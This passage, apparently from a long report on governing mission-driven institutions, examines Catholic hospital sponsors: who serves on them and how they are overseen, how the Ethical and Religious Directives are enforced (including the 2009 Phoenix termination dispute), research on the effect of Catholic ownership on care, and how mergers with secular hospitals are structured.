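Returns were highest, however, where company directors made up a small share of the foundation's board (up to a quarter, or one or two people on a typical board of six). Companies with no overlap did worse than average, though they were only 7 per cent of the sample, or about eight companies. This pattern fits both sides of the argument, since one or two insiders can keep a foundation informed, but a board full of them is left to monitor itself. The two boards overlapped completely at 39 per cent of the companies.

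Hansmann and Thomsen think the gap is too large for overlap alone to explain. Companies with separate boards tended to differ in other ways, such as having outside shareholders. But many foundations seem to have ended up with their structure because of the founder's family and friends, not because anyone thought it would suit the business, which makes it less likely that the better companies simply chose separate boards.

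A later study, the unfinished draft *Performance Drivers in Foundation-owned Firms* (Kuhn and Thomsen, 2018), is less encouraging. It sorted 305 firms into high, medium and low performers by returns and growth. Board overlap made little difference in the simple comparison, although the draft's summary still lists board independence among the causes of good performance.

Danish lawmakers have nevertheless turned against overlap. They used to require more than half the board members of a foundation that owned a bank to also sit on the bank's board. Several of these banks failed after the 2008 financial crisis, and critics partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations. The legislature dropped the requirement in 2011, after seeing early results from Hansmann and Thomsen's research. Under a later rule, industrial foundations in general should avoid a majority overlap or explain why they have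 one.

All these figures concern profit, and a Catholic sponsor cares about other things. But directors probably find it even harder to judge their own work when the goal is a mission, because it is easier to deceive oneself about a vague promise to serve the poor than about a loss in the accounts. The Danish structure is also closer to OpenAI's, in which the foundation and company have overlapping boards, than to a hospital system's.

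### What surveys of sponsors have found

There is very little research on how well Catholic sponsors do their job. Pascoe, Calder and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusive Governance in a Synodal Church*, identified 58 sponsors of hospitals, schools and other services in English-speaking countries. They sent each a questionnaire and invited its members to a 90-minute group discussion. They report a response rate of 65 per cent overall, but only 11 per cent, or about two sponsors, among the 18 in American health care.

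The average sponsor had 8.4 members. About 84 per cent of members had served on a board, but only 25 per cent had a qualification in governance and 32 per cent had one in theology. These figures can't show whether sponsors protect the mission. The researchers also used appreciative inquiry, which involves deliberately asking positive questions, so they were unlikely to hear much about failures.

William Cox, a sponsor of the Providence system, and John Mudd, a former director of three Catholic systems, wrote *Effective Catholic Health Care Sponsors Are Elders, Guides and Guardians* (Health Progress, 2024). They say that things rarely go seriously wrong, but that sponsors have removed the chief executive and the board in a few cases, which they don't name or count. If sponsors rarely step in, it may be because they guide their boards well or because they fail to notice problems. Nobody seems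 to have compared what happens to the mission under distinct, hybrid and mirror sponsors.

### Choosing, preparing and replacing members

Until 2009 the founding orders appointed the members of Trinity's sponsor. Since January 2010 the members have chosen their own successors, and nobody can join Trinity's board without joining the sponsor. Orders that joined later could each name a representative who suggests candidates and attends the nominating committee without a vote. The representative can also ratify or veto changes to the founding principles, but the board could depart far from those principles without changing their text.

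Some other sponsors' charters require a certain number of members to be sisters, brothers or priests from religious orders, and others require a majority of members to be Catholic. Bishops help appoint the members of some sponsors in several countries, including the United States.

Cox and Mudd say most new sponsors have already worked in management or served on the board of a Catholic institution. Such people understand hospitals, but they may sympathise too readily with managers who want to do what they once did. A separate sponsor can have this problem even if none of its members currently sits on the board.

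Catholics call the preparation for the role "formation", because it is meant to shape a person's character and faith as well as add to their knowledge. Trinity's sponsor requires it in its bylaws. Members study the sisters' history, canon law and the rules on Church property, and talk to sponsors from other systems. In *Canonical Issues Associated with Ministerial Public Juridic Persons*, Glendinning adds bioethics to the subjects and argues that formation should continue throughout a member's service, with money set aside for it. But a lay sponsor with a career elsewhere can't match a sister's years of training. Bouchard warned in *Commonweal* that the Catholic Health Association's programme lacked the capacity to meet the growing need.

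Replacing the sisters is harder still. According to Bouchard, the Vatican office responsible for religious orders approves a new sponsor only if the applicants can show that members of religious orders will serve on it for the foreseeable future. It has rejected at least one group that couldn't. Yet orders set up these sponsors largely because the orders are running out of members. A sponsor could recruit a sister from an unrelated order, but she might know little about the founders' traditions.

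Australia and New Zealand have gone further towards lay control. Pascoe and colleagues found that 95 per cent of sponsors' members there were laypeople and 3 per cent belonged to religious orders. They suggest that Australian orders may feel less need for seats because many sponsors' statutes let the founders intervene in formation and mission. That power to intervene will also disappear if the founding order ceases to exist.

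### Whom the sponsor answers to

A sponsor is accountable to the Church authority that created it. Pascoe and colleagues counted 39 sponsors created by the Vatican office for religious orders, 14 by local bishops, and five by national bishops' conferences.

The bishop of each diocese where the sponsor works also has a say. Glendinning explains that bishops must visit all or part of their diocese every year and that these visits can include the sponsor's institutions. The bishop watches over Catholic teaching in particular and can interpret the Directives or withdraw the Catholic name from a hospital. A system may operate in as many as 20 dioceses, so its sponsor may have to satisfy 20 bishops. Bouchard writes that a bishop used to call the head of the religious order when something went wrong, but now has to call the sponsor's chair, who is often a layperson.

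This oversight is formal, but the overseers often know little about the sponsors. Bouchard says in Commonweal that most bishops don't understand ministerial juridic persons well. When Pascoe and colleagues contacted the bishops' conference of England and Wales, it had no list of them and didn't know the term. In the United States, the researchers found that hospital systems rarely named their sponsors' members on their websites. They tried for nine months to reach seven American sponsors and couldn't. A nurse who thought a hospital was neglecting its mission might also have trouble reaching its sponsor.

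It is also unclear who in Rome should oversee a sponsor with no connection to a religious order. Morrisey raised the question in *Our Sponsors* (2013) after some sponsors asked to become self-perpetuating. More than a decade later, Glendinning still treats it as open and favours a commission drawn from several Vatican offices.

### Six questions about Lakeside's next sponsor

Suppose Lakeside's order has 14 sisters left and wants to hand its powers to a new body of seven people. It proposes two sisters, two current directors, the hospital's former chief executive, a lawyer and a theologian.

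Only four of the members are independent, a majority of one. The two directors would be reviewing proposals they had already voted on, and the former chief executive might be reluctant to criticise old colleagues. The Danish results suggest that one or two directors are useful as a source of information, so the order could keep both directors and replace the former chief executive.

The members need to know enough about both the hospital and the mission. The theologian can recognise a breach of the Directives but may not understand a bond issue. All seven also need a way to learn about decisions that don't come to them for approval, such as a cut in free care, so the bylaws should let them question hospital staff directly.

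Someone has to do the sponsor's work between meetings, but some Danish foundations have no staff or offices of their own. If Lakeside's managers write every briefing, the sponsor will mostly see the problems they want it to see. Even one part-time adviser whom the hospital can't dismiss would help.

The members need enough time for the role. Pascoe and colleagues found that some sponsors meet only every two to four months. If a buyer wants an answer in three weeks, Lakeside's board will press the sponsor for a quick approval. The sponsor should decide in advance how to call an urgent meeting and what happens if it doesn't reply.

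If the seven members choose their own successors, they may gradually fill the body with retired directors whom they know and like. The order could set fixed terms and limit the number of former directors. It could also ask an outside institution to appoint some members, as Carlsberg's foundation does for its whole board.

If Lakeside's sponsor itself fails, the bishop or Rome could step in, but they would need regular reports to know that something was wrong and a right, enforceable in state court, to remove members. A secular mission body such as Anthropic's trust has no church authority above it, so its founders have to give this power to someone else or leave the trustees to correct themselves.

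## Turning doctrine into rules and checking that they are followed

Even a well-chosen sponsor is rarely present when someone at the hospital makes a decision that matters to the mission. A patient about to have a Caesarean section at Lakeside at two in the morning might ask the surgeon to tie her tubes during the same operation. The surgeon won't phone the theologian at that hour, so Lakeside needs a rule that already covers the request, and the sponsor needs a way to find out later whether the surgeon followed it.

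### From the bishops' text to a surgeon's contract

Catholic hospitals take their rules from the Ethical and Religious Directives. These began in 1921 as a short set of norms, according to Health Progress' *The Road to Revision* (2026), and the US bishops took over writing them from the Catholic Health Association in time for the second edition in 1971. Each of the current edition's six parts opens with an essay on Church teaching, followed by numbered directives.

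On sterilisation, the essay teaches that sex in marriage both unites the couple and is open to children, and that nobody may separate the two. Few surgeons could tell from this whether a particular operation is allowed. Directive 53 is much easier to apply. It bans direct sterilisation, whether permanent or temporary, but allows a procedure that causes sterility if its direct effect is to cure or relieve "a present and serious pathology" and no simpler treatment is available. A surgeon may therefore remove a cancerous womb, but may not tie a woman's tubes to prevent another pregnancy that would be dangerous, since that danger is not yet present.

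The bishops' national vote doesn't make any of this binding on a particular hospital. Their national conference, the USCCB, recommends that each bishop implement the Directives, and a bishop can then make them Church law in his diocese. Bishop Fernandes of Columbus, Ohio, announced in *Decree updates Ethical and Religious Directives for healthcare providers* that he had done this for 23 counties, six days after the vote on the current edition. The news site Zeale reported that Minnesota's six bishops waited until February 2026.

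A surgeon who isn't Catholic can ignore a bishop's decree, so the hospital has to put the rule into documents that state law recognises. Under Directive 5, it must adopt the Directives as policy, teach them to staff, and make following them a condition of employment and of medical privileges, which are a hospital's permission for a doctor to treat patients there. Many American doctors have privileges at hospitals that don't employ them. A surgeon who accepts the Directives when applying for privileges can lose those privileges for breaking them.

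Some people fall outside both groups. Suppose a gynaecologist rents an office in a building that Lakeside owns. The gynaecologist doesn't need privileges to fit contraceptive implants there, so Lakeside can forbid it only by writing the restriction into the lease before the tenant signs. Catholic systems used their contracts with insurers in a similar way, by including the paragraph about the Directives that Ruth Hollenbeck remembered.

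Checking for forbidden operations is fairly easy, because hospitals record a code for each procedure. Someone at Lakeside could search the codes every month for tubal ligations and ask the surgeons to explain any that turn up. Other rules are harder to check. Directive 27 forbids staff to refer a patient elsewhere for a forbidden procedure, but a doctor can suggest another hospital in a private conversation that is never recorded.

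### The 2025 revision

The bishops approved the seventh edition by 206 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions (Deseret News, 2025). In *Changes in the Seventh Edition of the Ethical and Religious Directives* (2025), a summary for Catholics, the priest Tom Knoblach writes that the most substantive additions concern gender medicine. Directive 28 now bars surgery, hormones or genetic interventions that aim to give a patient the sexual characteristics of the opposite sex. Under Directive 29, hospitals should use "all appropriate resources" other than these interventions to relieve the suffering of people with gender dysphoria. Under Directive 60, a hospital will not help patients who intend to end their lives by refusing food and drink, though it should continue to treat their pain.

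Nathaniel Hibner, an ethicist at the Catholic Health Association, said in Catholic Health World's *Bishops' updated directives revise language and guidance, but not the basics* (2025) that the changes "reflect already established church teaching", but he expected their extent to surprise people who hadn't been involved in the revision. Health Progress' *The Updated ERDs as Catalyst for Engagement on Medical, Ethical Questions* (2026) found that the new edition mattered mostly because it gave hospitals a reason to retrain staff and talk to their bishops again.

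A revision can still cause trouble for a sponsor that drafted its documents carelessly. Lakeside's bylaws require it to follow the Directives but don't mention an edition. If they mean the edition currently in force, the bishops can change Lakeside's rules without a vote by its board or its sponsor. If they mean the edition in force when the order wrote the bylaws, Lakeside's rules will gradually diverge from the Church's. The order's lawyers should specify in the bylaws which edition applies.

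### Who decides an unclear case

The bishops say in their preamble that the Directives don't cover every complex issue in detail. Staff who are unsure can ask the hospital's ethics committee, or use whatever other form of ethics consultation the hospital offers under Directive 37. The committee gives advice, recommends policies, and can consult Church-approved theologians on questions that Church authorities haven't settled. But the local bishop makes the final decision, so a system that operates in several dioceses may get different answers to the same question.

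Hibner writes in Health Progress that the Directives are "not a rule book" but a moral and spiritual compass. That is an odd description of a document that hospitals must enforce as a condition of employment, but it fits better when an ethics committee has to reason from general principles about a case nobody foresaw.

The committee may have only hours to do this, while the bishop may not hear about the case for months. If the bishop then disagrees, the hospital has already acted, as happened in Phoenix.

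### A termination at St. Joseph's Hospital

In October 2009 a 27-year-old woman in Phoenix, a Catholic with four children, learned that she was pregnant. She had pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs), which pregnancy makes worse. Her specialist thought her chances of surviving the pregnancy were close to 50-50 and advised her that ending it was safest. She decided to continue the pregnancy.

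On 3 November the woman entered St. Joseph's Hospital, 11 weeks pregnant and with her heart failing. According to her medical chart, her risk of death was close to 100 per cent if the pregnancy continued. The ethics committee decided that ending the pregnancy would not be a direct abortion under the Directives. Doctors operated on 5 November, and she survived.

Directive 45 banned abortion without exception, and its wording at the time defined abortion to include any procedure "whose sole immediate effect is the termination of pregnancy before viability". Directive 47 allowed treatment for a pregnant woman's serious illness, even if the fetus would die, as long as the treatment's direct purpose was to cure her and it couldn't safely wait. The hospital and the bishop accepted both rules but disagreed about which one covered this operation.

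The theologian M. Therese Lysaught defended the hospital in *Moral Analysis of an Intervention Performed at St. Joseph's Hospital* (2011), written for the hospital's parent company, Catholic Healthcare West (later Dignity Health). Lysaught argued that the fetus was already dying and that nobody could save it, inside the womb or outside. The strain on the mother's heart came from the placenta, which takes over the production of pregnancy hormones at about ten weeks. The fetus's death alone would not have relieved that strain, so the doctors didn't use the death as a means of saving her. On this reading of Catholic tradition, "direct" describes what a person intends, regardless of how physically direct the killing is.

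Thomas Olmsted, the bishop of Phoenix, wrote in *St. Joseph's Hospital no longer Catholic* (2010) that the staff had killed a healthy baby instead of treating the mother's disease. The bishops' Committee on Doctrine supported this reasoning with two examples in the USCCB's *The Distinction Between Direct Abortion and Legitimate Medical Procedures* (2010). Surgeons may remove a pregnant woman's cancerous uterus, because the operation treats the diseased organ and the fetus dies as a side effect. But they may not end a pregnancy to relieve an overburdened organ, because that operation helps the organ only through the abortion.

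The second example closely resembles the Phoenix case, and the committee's test is easier to apply than one that depends on intentions. But it requires doctors to identify the diseased organ. The hospital's ethics committee said it was the placenta, while an article in the Jesuit magazine America pointed out that nobody clearly knows what causes pulmonary hypertension. So although the rule had no exceptions, someone still had to judge what counted as an abortion.

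The 2025 edition makes the hospital's reading harder to defend. Directive 45 now covers any intervention whose sole immediate effect is to destroy a living fetus or remove it from the uterus before viability, "whether chosen for its own sake or for a further end". An ethics committee could still argue that removing a dangerous placenta is a second immediate effect, and the wording of Directive 47 has not changed.

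### What the bishop could do about it

Bishop Olmsted declared that Sister Margaret McBride, a hospital executive who had served on the ethics committee, had incurred excommunication. She resigned as vice president for mission services at his request, but then took another vice president's post at the same hospital.

In November 2010, according to the National Catholic Reporter, Olmsted demanded that the hospital acknowledge in writing that the procedure was an abortion, accept a diocesan process for certifying that the hospital followed Catholic doctrine, and give its medical staff continuing training under outside supervision. The two sides couldn't agree, and on 21 December Olmsted withdrew the hospital's right to call itself Catholic and banned Mass in its chapel.

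By then Olmsted had a second complaint. The hospital and its parent were partners in Mercy Care Plan, a health insurance plan with 368,000 members and annual revenue of nearly $2 billion, which covered contraception, sterilisation and some abortions. The plan was 26 years old and Olmsted had been bishop for seven years, but he wrote that nobody had told him about these services until a few weeks earlier. The hospital replied that a separate company administered the family planning benefits with separate funding. Olmsted's late discovery of the coverage probably helps explain why he wanted a certification process.

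The hospital said it would do the same again in a similar case. In Dignity Health's *Bishop Olmsted Announcement* (2011), it also said its policies would not change and it would still refuse elective abortions and sterilisations. It kept the name St. Joseph's, and the Sisters of Mercy, who had founded it, continued to work there. The Catholic Health Association backed the hospital.

So the bishop's strongest penalty seems to have had little effect on medical care. Olmsted could withdraw the Catholic name and the sacraments, but he lacked a corporate member's power to replace the board. He could only ask for McBride's resignation. Losing the Catholic name hurts a hospital only if its patients, staff or donors care about it.

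However, St. Joseph's said it would keep nearly all the rules even though no bishop's approval was at stake. This suggests that rules can outlast the authority that enforces them once a hospital has adopted them as its own policy, but the evidence is one hospital's statement of what it intended to do.

Relations improved slowly. By December 2011 McBride was no longer excommunicated, and in January 2012 Catholic Healthcare West reorganised as a secular company called Dignity Health, according to Catholic News Agency. The timing alone doesn't show that the dispute caused the change. In March 2020 Mass returned to the chapel, and the hospital, the diocese and Creighton University formed a joint committee. A priest on the committee called this "an important step, but not a final step" in The Catholic Sun's *Presence of Eucharist, celebration of Mass restored at St. Joseph Hospital* (2020). Dignity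 Health said the committee would not affect medical treatment.

By 2025 the hospital had a vice president responsible for its Catholic identity, and new employees learned about the Directives at orientation. The Catholic Sun's *St. Joseph's Hospital* also describes plans for the local bishop to celebrate Mass there for the hospital's 130th anniversary, but doesn't mention a decree restoring its Catholic status.

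### Whether the rules change care

The best evidence comes from hospitals that changed owners. *Reproductive Health Care in Catholic-Owned Hospitals* (Hill, Slusky and Ginther, 2017) uses discharge records from 1,002 hospitals in six states between 1998 and 2013. During that time, 37 of them became Catholic, stopped being Catholic, or did both. Comparing each hospital with itself over time removes the effect of fixed differences between hospitals, such as location.

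Catholic ownership cut tubal ligations per bed by 31 per cent. Caesarean sections, which the Directives allow, didn't change significantly, so a loss of maternity patients doesn't explain the drop. In the raw figures, a non-Catholic hospital with 100 beds performed about 46 tubal ligations a year and a Catholic one about 19.

This is a large effect, but a ban that everyone followed would have brought the number close to zero. Part of the explanation may be that the study counted every hospital in a Catholic system as Catholic, and some of these don't follow all the Directives. One example is Chandler Regional, a non-Catholic hospital near Phoenix that belonged to Catholic Healthcare West. However, the results were similar when the researchers counted only hospitals that were Catholic themselves. Sales can also blur the comparison, because the buyer of a Catholic hospital sometimes promises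 to keep the religious restrictions.

Some doctors also work around the rules. In interviews that Hill and colleagues cite, some obstetricians said they had deliberately disregarded protocol when they thought a patient was in danger. Hill and colleagues also cite a survey by Stulberg and colleagues, which found that 22 per cent of American obstetricians and gynaecologists worked mainly in a religious institution, and that 37 per cent of these had experienced a conflict over its religious policies. The survey covered religious workplaces of all kinds, and a conflict doesn't mean the doctor broke a rule.

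Patients find alternatives as well. Women whose hospital became Catholic between two births were 50 per cent more likely to switch to a non-Catholic hospital for the second. Ohio State University's *Tubal ligation half as likely for moms who deliver at Catholic hospitals* (2022) describes a study of 17,098 births in which women who had delivered at Catholic and other hospitals were equally likely to be using some highly effective form of birth control two to six months later. The ban changed which method they used more than whether they used one. But Michelle Menegay, the study's first author, said that some women who want a tubal ligation will never get one if they miss the chance at delivery.

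### Whether the rules harm patients

Critics argue that the Directives prevent doctors from giving good care. Columbia Law School's *Bearing Faith* says the restrictions differ significantly from the medical profession's standards and may affect women of colour most. Hill and colleagues found that the fall in tubal ligations disproportionately affected Hispanic mothers. They also describe a Michigan woman who sued the bishops' conference after a Catholic hospital turned her away during a miscarriage at 18 weeks.

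The Phoenix case shows that a patient's life can depend on how the Directives are applied. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, noted that Olmsted's letter to the hospital's parent company didn't deny that the procedure was necessary to save the woman's life. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, objects that the Directives don't allow doctors to end a pregnancy early to prevent a life-threatening condition. Even Lysaught's argument wouldn't have justified a termination in October, when the patient faced roughly even odds of dying, because it depended on the fetus being beyond saving. She didn't want a termination then, but another woman in her position might.

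Such a patient can go elsewhere, and under Directive 27 the hospital should help to transfer her safely to a provider she has chosen independently. But she has to know that she needs to go elsewhere. Under Directive 26, doctors must tell patients about reasonable and "morally legitimate" alternatives, which could leave out the one she needs. Many patients don't expect such limits. *Women's Expectation of Receiving Reproductive Health Care at Catholic and Non-Catholic Hospitals* reports an experiment in which 70 per cent of women who considered a Catholic hospital expected it to provide tubal ligation, compared with 78 per cent of those who considered a nonreligious one.

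The Church's reply is mainly moral. The USCCB committee wrote that a good end "cannot justify an evil means", however tragic the circumstances. Sister Mary Haddad, the president of the Catholic Health Association, said that the new edition reaffirms the dignity of all persons and their right to life from conception (Haddad (2025)). If the fetus has the same right to life as its mother, then it is a patient too, and a doctor who kills it to save her wrongs it. Someone who rejects that premise will see a hospital letting a woman die for a belief she may not share, and better medical data won't settle the disagreement.

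Data can help answer the narrower question of how often the rules injure people. Hill and colleagues expected to find more complicated miscarriages under Catholic ownership but found some evidence of fewer. They found no sign that severe complications among mothers became less common, so they didn't conclude that care had improved. These results are reassuring about typical care, but they can't rule out rare disasters. A non-Catholic hospital with 100 beds recorded only about 1.4 complicated miscarriages or stillbirths a year, and the study had 37 hospitals that changed status, so a case like the one in Phoenix wouldn't be noticeable in the averages.

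### Do general aims hold as well as prohibitions?

Directive 3 is much vaguer than the ban on sterilisation. It says Catholic health care "should distinguish itself" by serving and speaking up for people at the margins of society, including the poor and the uninsured. Like most mission statements, it sets no numerical targets, so a bishop would struggle to prove that a hospital had broken it.

If named prohibitions are followed more reliably than general aims, Catholic ownership should change sterilisation rates more than it changes care for the poor. The available figures mostly fit this. In Schulte and colleagues' study, a Catholic takeover made a hospital only slightly more likely to offer charity care, and a hospital that offers it may still provide little. SSM Health's reported community benefits were well below the average for nonprofit hospitals, so we shouldn't assume that the amount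 is large.

Hill and colleagues provide another indication, though they collected it for a different purpose. They checked whether a hospital's reproductive patients changed when it became or stopped being Catholic. The share on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, changed by 0.1 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are also consistent with a rise or fall of about 7 points. Hospitals also don't fully control which patients they get. Still, these figures show nothing like the 31 per cent drop in tubal ligations.

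St. Joseph's reported $92 million in community benefits in 2009, but that total included research, medical education and unpaid Medicaid costs as well as charity care. A sponsor couldn't tell from the total whether the hospital was treating more poor patients than a secular hospital would.

The comparison isn't a clean test of how to write a rule. Refusing to tie a patient's tubes costs a hospital little, while treating someone who can't pay costs money every time. Bishops also seem to watch sterilisations more closely than free care. Earlier in 2010 the bishop of Baker in Oregon had stopped recognising St. Charles Medical Center in Bend as Catholic because it performed tubal ligations. Neither that dispute nor the one in Phoenix was about too little free care. Researchers can also count operations more easily than they can measure generosity, so they are more likely to detect a change in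 the number of operations.

Chaplaincy helps separate some of these explanations. Directive 10 says that a Catholic hospital should provide pastoral care, which is a duty to act and costs money. Yet in Schulte and colleagues' study, Catholic takeovers had more than twice as large an effect on chaplaincy as on charity care. Anyone can see whether a hospital has a chaplain, so a duty to act may hold reasonably well if it is concrete and easy to check. The difference may also arise because a few chaplains cost far less than a large programme of free care.

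During the 2025 revision, the Catholic Health Association asked the bishops to emphasise obligations over prohibitions, and principles and virtues over procedures. A sponsor that follows both suggestions may end up with more duties like Directive 3, which nobody can enforce. Lakeside's bylaw requiring $2 million a year for free dental care is less inspiring, but a bookkeeper can check it. The order would still have to require Lakeside to count the care at cost. If Lakeside could use its list prices, it could raise them each year, treat fewer patients and still report that it had met the target.

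## Structuring a merger with a secular partner

The order can write such a rule into Lakeside's bylaws because it is Lakeside's only corporate member. But if Lakeside runs short of money, it may have to merge with a hospital whose surgeons tie patients' tubes every week. The order would then have to decide how closely it may work with those surgeons and negotiate which powers it keeps.

Many Catholic hospitals have faced this problem. Nearly 1,600 hospital mergers took place in the United States between 1998 and 2017, according to *Acquisition and Partnerships Between Secular and Catholic Health Organizations*, and hospitals in shrinking rural markets may have to merge or close. Singer and Lantz (1999) reported in *The Coming Millennium* that 67 hospitals had stopped being Catholic since 1984 because of a sale or merger.

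### The principle of cooperation

Catholic theologians use the principle of cooperation to judge how far someone may work with people who are doing wrong. In the USCCB's version, people cooperate "formally" if they share the wrongdoer's intention, or if they take a direct part in the act for some other reason. Authorising, approving or giving directions for the act counts as formal cooperation. Formal cooperation is always wrong, so Lakeside's chief executive couldn't sign a policy allowing tubal ligations, even just to keep a partner happy.

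People cooperate "materially" if they contribute to a wrongful act without sharing the wrongdoer's intention or taking a direct part. Material cooperation can be acceptable, depending on how much the contribution matters, how serious the wrong is and what good the cooperation protects. Theologians call it "immediate" when the cooperator is in effect doing the same thing as the wrongdoer, and "mediate" when the two actions stay separate. Directive 70 forbids immediate material cooperation in abortion, euthanasia, assisted suicide and direct sterilisation. A Catholic hospital can therefore have a partner that performs sterilisations only if the hospital's own contribution is mediate.

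John Haas, president of the National Catholic Bioethics Center, said in the National Catholic Register's *Catholic-Secular Health-Care Partnerships Prompt Scrutiny* that a Catholic and a secular hospital could save millions of dollars a year by sharing a laundry, but couldn't share a pharmacy that dispensed oral contraceptives. *Acquisition and Partnerships Between Secular and Catholic Health Organizations* recommends that sterilisations inside a shared system be billed separately, use separately bought supplies, take place in a room that the Catholic hospital neither owns nor directly leases, and be performed by surgeons whom it isn't paying at the time.

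A patient might hardly notice any of this. The principle is meant to settle whether the Catholic hospital shares responsibility for sterilisations, not to reduce their number. The separation matters a great deal if it is wrong to take part in an act that others would carry out anyway, though someone who cares only about the number will find the separate bill pointless.

A deal that passes this test can still fail because of "scandal", which in Catholic usage means leading others to do wrong. If a sterilisation clinic opened inside a building with a cross on the roof, people might conclude that the Church approved. Bishops have to guess what the public will think, and Singer and Lantz warn that bishops can differ widely.

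### The partnership rules of 2018

Part Six of the Directives covers partnerships. Its current text grew out of a dispute over Catholic Healthcare West, which became the secular Dignity Health in 2012. The archbishop of San Francisco decided that the plan was consistent with Church teaching, but other bishops and theologians disagreed. In April 2013 the bishops' conference asked Rome whether a Catholic system could become non-Catholic. The Vatican's doctrinal office didn't answer directly, but in February 2014 it sent 17 principles for judging partnerships. The bishops drew on these when they rewrote Part Six in June 2018. According to Knoblach, the 2025 edition left it unchanged.

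Directive 74 is the most important rule for dividing up powers. It requires whatever a Catholic institution controls, "whether by acquisition, governance, or management", to follow Church teaching in full. Under Directive 73, the institution's administrators and employees may not manage forbidden procedures, assist with them, refer patients for them or benefit from the revenue. Directive 75 bars the institution from setting up another organisation to provide these procedures, or from drafting that organisation's bylaws.

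Directive 76 applies to people who represent a Catholic institution on a non-Catholic partner's board. They must make their opposition to forbidden procedures known and refuse consent to decisions closely connected with those procedures. In *Compliance Concerns For Catholic Health Care Collaborations*, DiVarco, Slattery and Grogan point out that this requirement could conflict with a director's legal duty to act in the partner's best interest. It could also prevent the board from acting when a decision needs a unanimous vote.

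Under these rules, Lakeside's order has to end a secular partner's sterilisations if it gains control of the partner. To leave them alone, it has to hold fewer reserved powers over the partner, which is awkward for a sponsor used to collecting them. Cataldo (2014), in *CDF Principles for Collaboration with Non-Catholic Health Care Entities*, similarly reads the Vatican's principles as making the moral question depend on the nature of the reserved powers and the decisions of board members, rather than on part-ownership of a mixed system alone. On this reading, the order could probably vote on a shared system's overall budget but not on the budget of its sterilisation clinic.

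Experts disagree about how much changed in 2018. The Catholic Health Association's ethicists wrote in *US Bishops Revise Part Six of the Ethical and Religious Directives* (Health Care Ethics USA, 2018) that the revision contained no new teaching. DiVarco and colleagues think Directive 75 removed discretion that some bishops had used to let non-Catholic entities stay in a combined system. The ethicist John Gallagher, writing alongside Cataldo, had doubts about the Vatican principles themselves because they cited no earlier Church teaching.

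### What the bishop and Rome decide

The local bishop must approve a partnership if the Catholic institution is under his authority. If the institution answers to Rome instead, the partnership needs his *nihil obstat*, a statement that he doesn't object. When a system covers several dioceses, each bishop decides for his own, and the bishop where the system has its headquarters tries to build a consensus among them. Rome must also approve any large alienation of Church property. DiVarco and colleagues say that Church approvals haven't usually delayed sales, because the parties seek them while regulators review the deal, but they expect the 2018 rules to add time.

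One of the Vatican's principles requires that a Catholic hospital citing financial reasons for cooperating be under "grave pressure", which means that its survival is at stake. Financial advantage and even financial stability aren't enough. Health Care Ethics USA notes that the bishops left this test out of the Directives. If they apply it anyway, a hospital has its best moral argument for a compromise when it is nearly bankrupt, which is also when it has the least power to negotiate. Cataldo partly avoids this problem by arguing that a hospital can act earlier if market analysis shows it probably won't survive alone.

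### Full acquisition under the Directives

A sponsor keeps the most control if its own system takes over the secular hospital. The Catholic parent normally becomes the hospital's sole corporate member and can hold the same reserved powers over it as over its other hospitals. The former owner keeps only what it negotiates in the contract. Singer and Lantz report that Liberty Medical Center in Baltimore became Catholic in 1997 when it merged with Bon Secours Health System.

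Haas described Catholic clients who wanted to buy a community hospital, end its abortions and let it keep performing tubal ligations, which they considered less grave. Haas told them that a hospital owned, operated, managed and financed by a Catholic system is a Catholic hospital and can't allow either procedure. Directive 74 now supports this view.

Full acquisition removes the problem of cooperation, since nobody in the company may perform the forbidden procedures. But this is a large concession for the secular partner. KFF's *Is There a Common Ground?* examined four completed deals between Catholic and other hospitals, which it doesn't name, and no nonsectarian hospital in those deals agreed to follow the Directives.

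### A joint operating company

A Catholic sponsor and a secular partner can keep their own hospitals and set up a joint company to run them. Each owner still decides whether to sell or mortgage its buildings. The Catholic sponsor has to share control of services and spending, but it still owns its hospitals if the partnership breaks up.

According to Singer and Lantz, Church authorities typically approved this arrangement only if the secular hospital first got rid of the services the Directives forbid. Before joining Mercy Health System of Ohio, for example, the Community Hospital of Springfield built an independent clinic for sterilisations.

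In a 50-50 joint venture, the partners share ownership as well as management. KFF describes one between a Catholic system and a struggling public hospital. The Catholic system's ethicists and lawyer and the local bishop drew up a statement of common values, which became part of the contract. The statement banned direct abortion and assisted suicide, though doctors could still end a pregnancy to save a woman's life. The public hospital kept its other reproductive services and did not become Catholic. The two sides were equally represented on the new company's board, and the public hospital also kept its own elected board, mainly to oversee money that the Catholic system had contributed.

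Equally split boards weakened the charities in the tax cases, but they are less of a problem for partners who mainly want to preserve the terms they have already agreed.

Sponsors also need to know that the partner will stay. In 1996 the Sisters of Charity of St. Augustine formed a 50-50 venture with the for-profit chain Columbia/HCA, which paid more than $200 million for its half of a business with four acute-care hospitals. Two bishops with hospitals in their dioceses approved, a third refused, and the Vatican let the deal go ahead. In March 1999 it was announced that Columbia would sell its half by July. A sponsor needs the right to approve whoever buys its partner's share, or it may end up in business with a company it would not have chosen.

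### A shared parent with different rules for each hospital

A single parent can also own both Catholic and non-Catholic hospitals and apply the Directives only to the Catholic ones. The parent's board controls strategy and money for the whole system. The sponsor may keep reserved powers over the Catholic hospitals, but it has to share or give up power over the parent.

In one of KFF's cases, a Catholic hospital with 83 beds and too few patients merged with a large academic medical centre a few miles away. The Catholic campus kept following the Directives, while the medical centre continued to provide sterilisation, contraception and infertility treatment. The medical centre also continued to perform second-trimester abortions for medical reasons, but the bishop supported the merger because it didn't offer elective ones. Four organisations joined the new system and held equal numbers of seats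 on its board, and the contract gave the Catholic hospital further powers.

The religious orders gave up more control in the Dignity Health reorganisation. A self-perpetuating board would govern the parent company, so the orders could no longer count on choosing its members. Secular hospitals could join without stopping sterilisations, while the Catholic hospitals stayed Catholic and continued to refuse them.

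Dignity later merged with Catholic Health Initiatives to form CommonSpirit Health, which had 142 hospitals when the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, described the deal. The same people serve as CommonSpirit's board and its Catholic sponsor, so Directive 74 seems to require all its hospitals to follow the Directives. But California required the system's non-Catholic hospitals to keep providing services that the Directives may forbid, and the Church still approved the merger. Either the parent's powers over those hospitals don't count as control under Directive 74, or the bishops tolerated an exception. The advocacy group couldn't tell how the Church would treat the next such merger.

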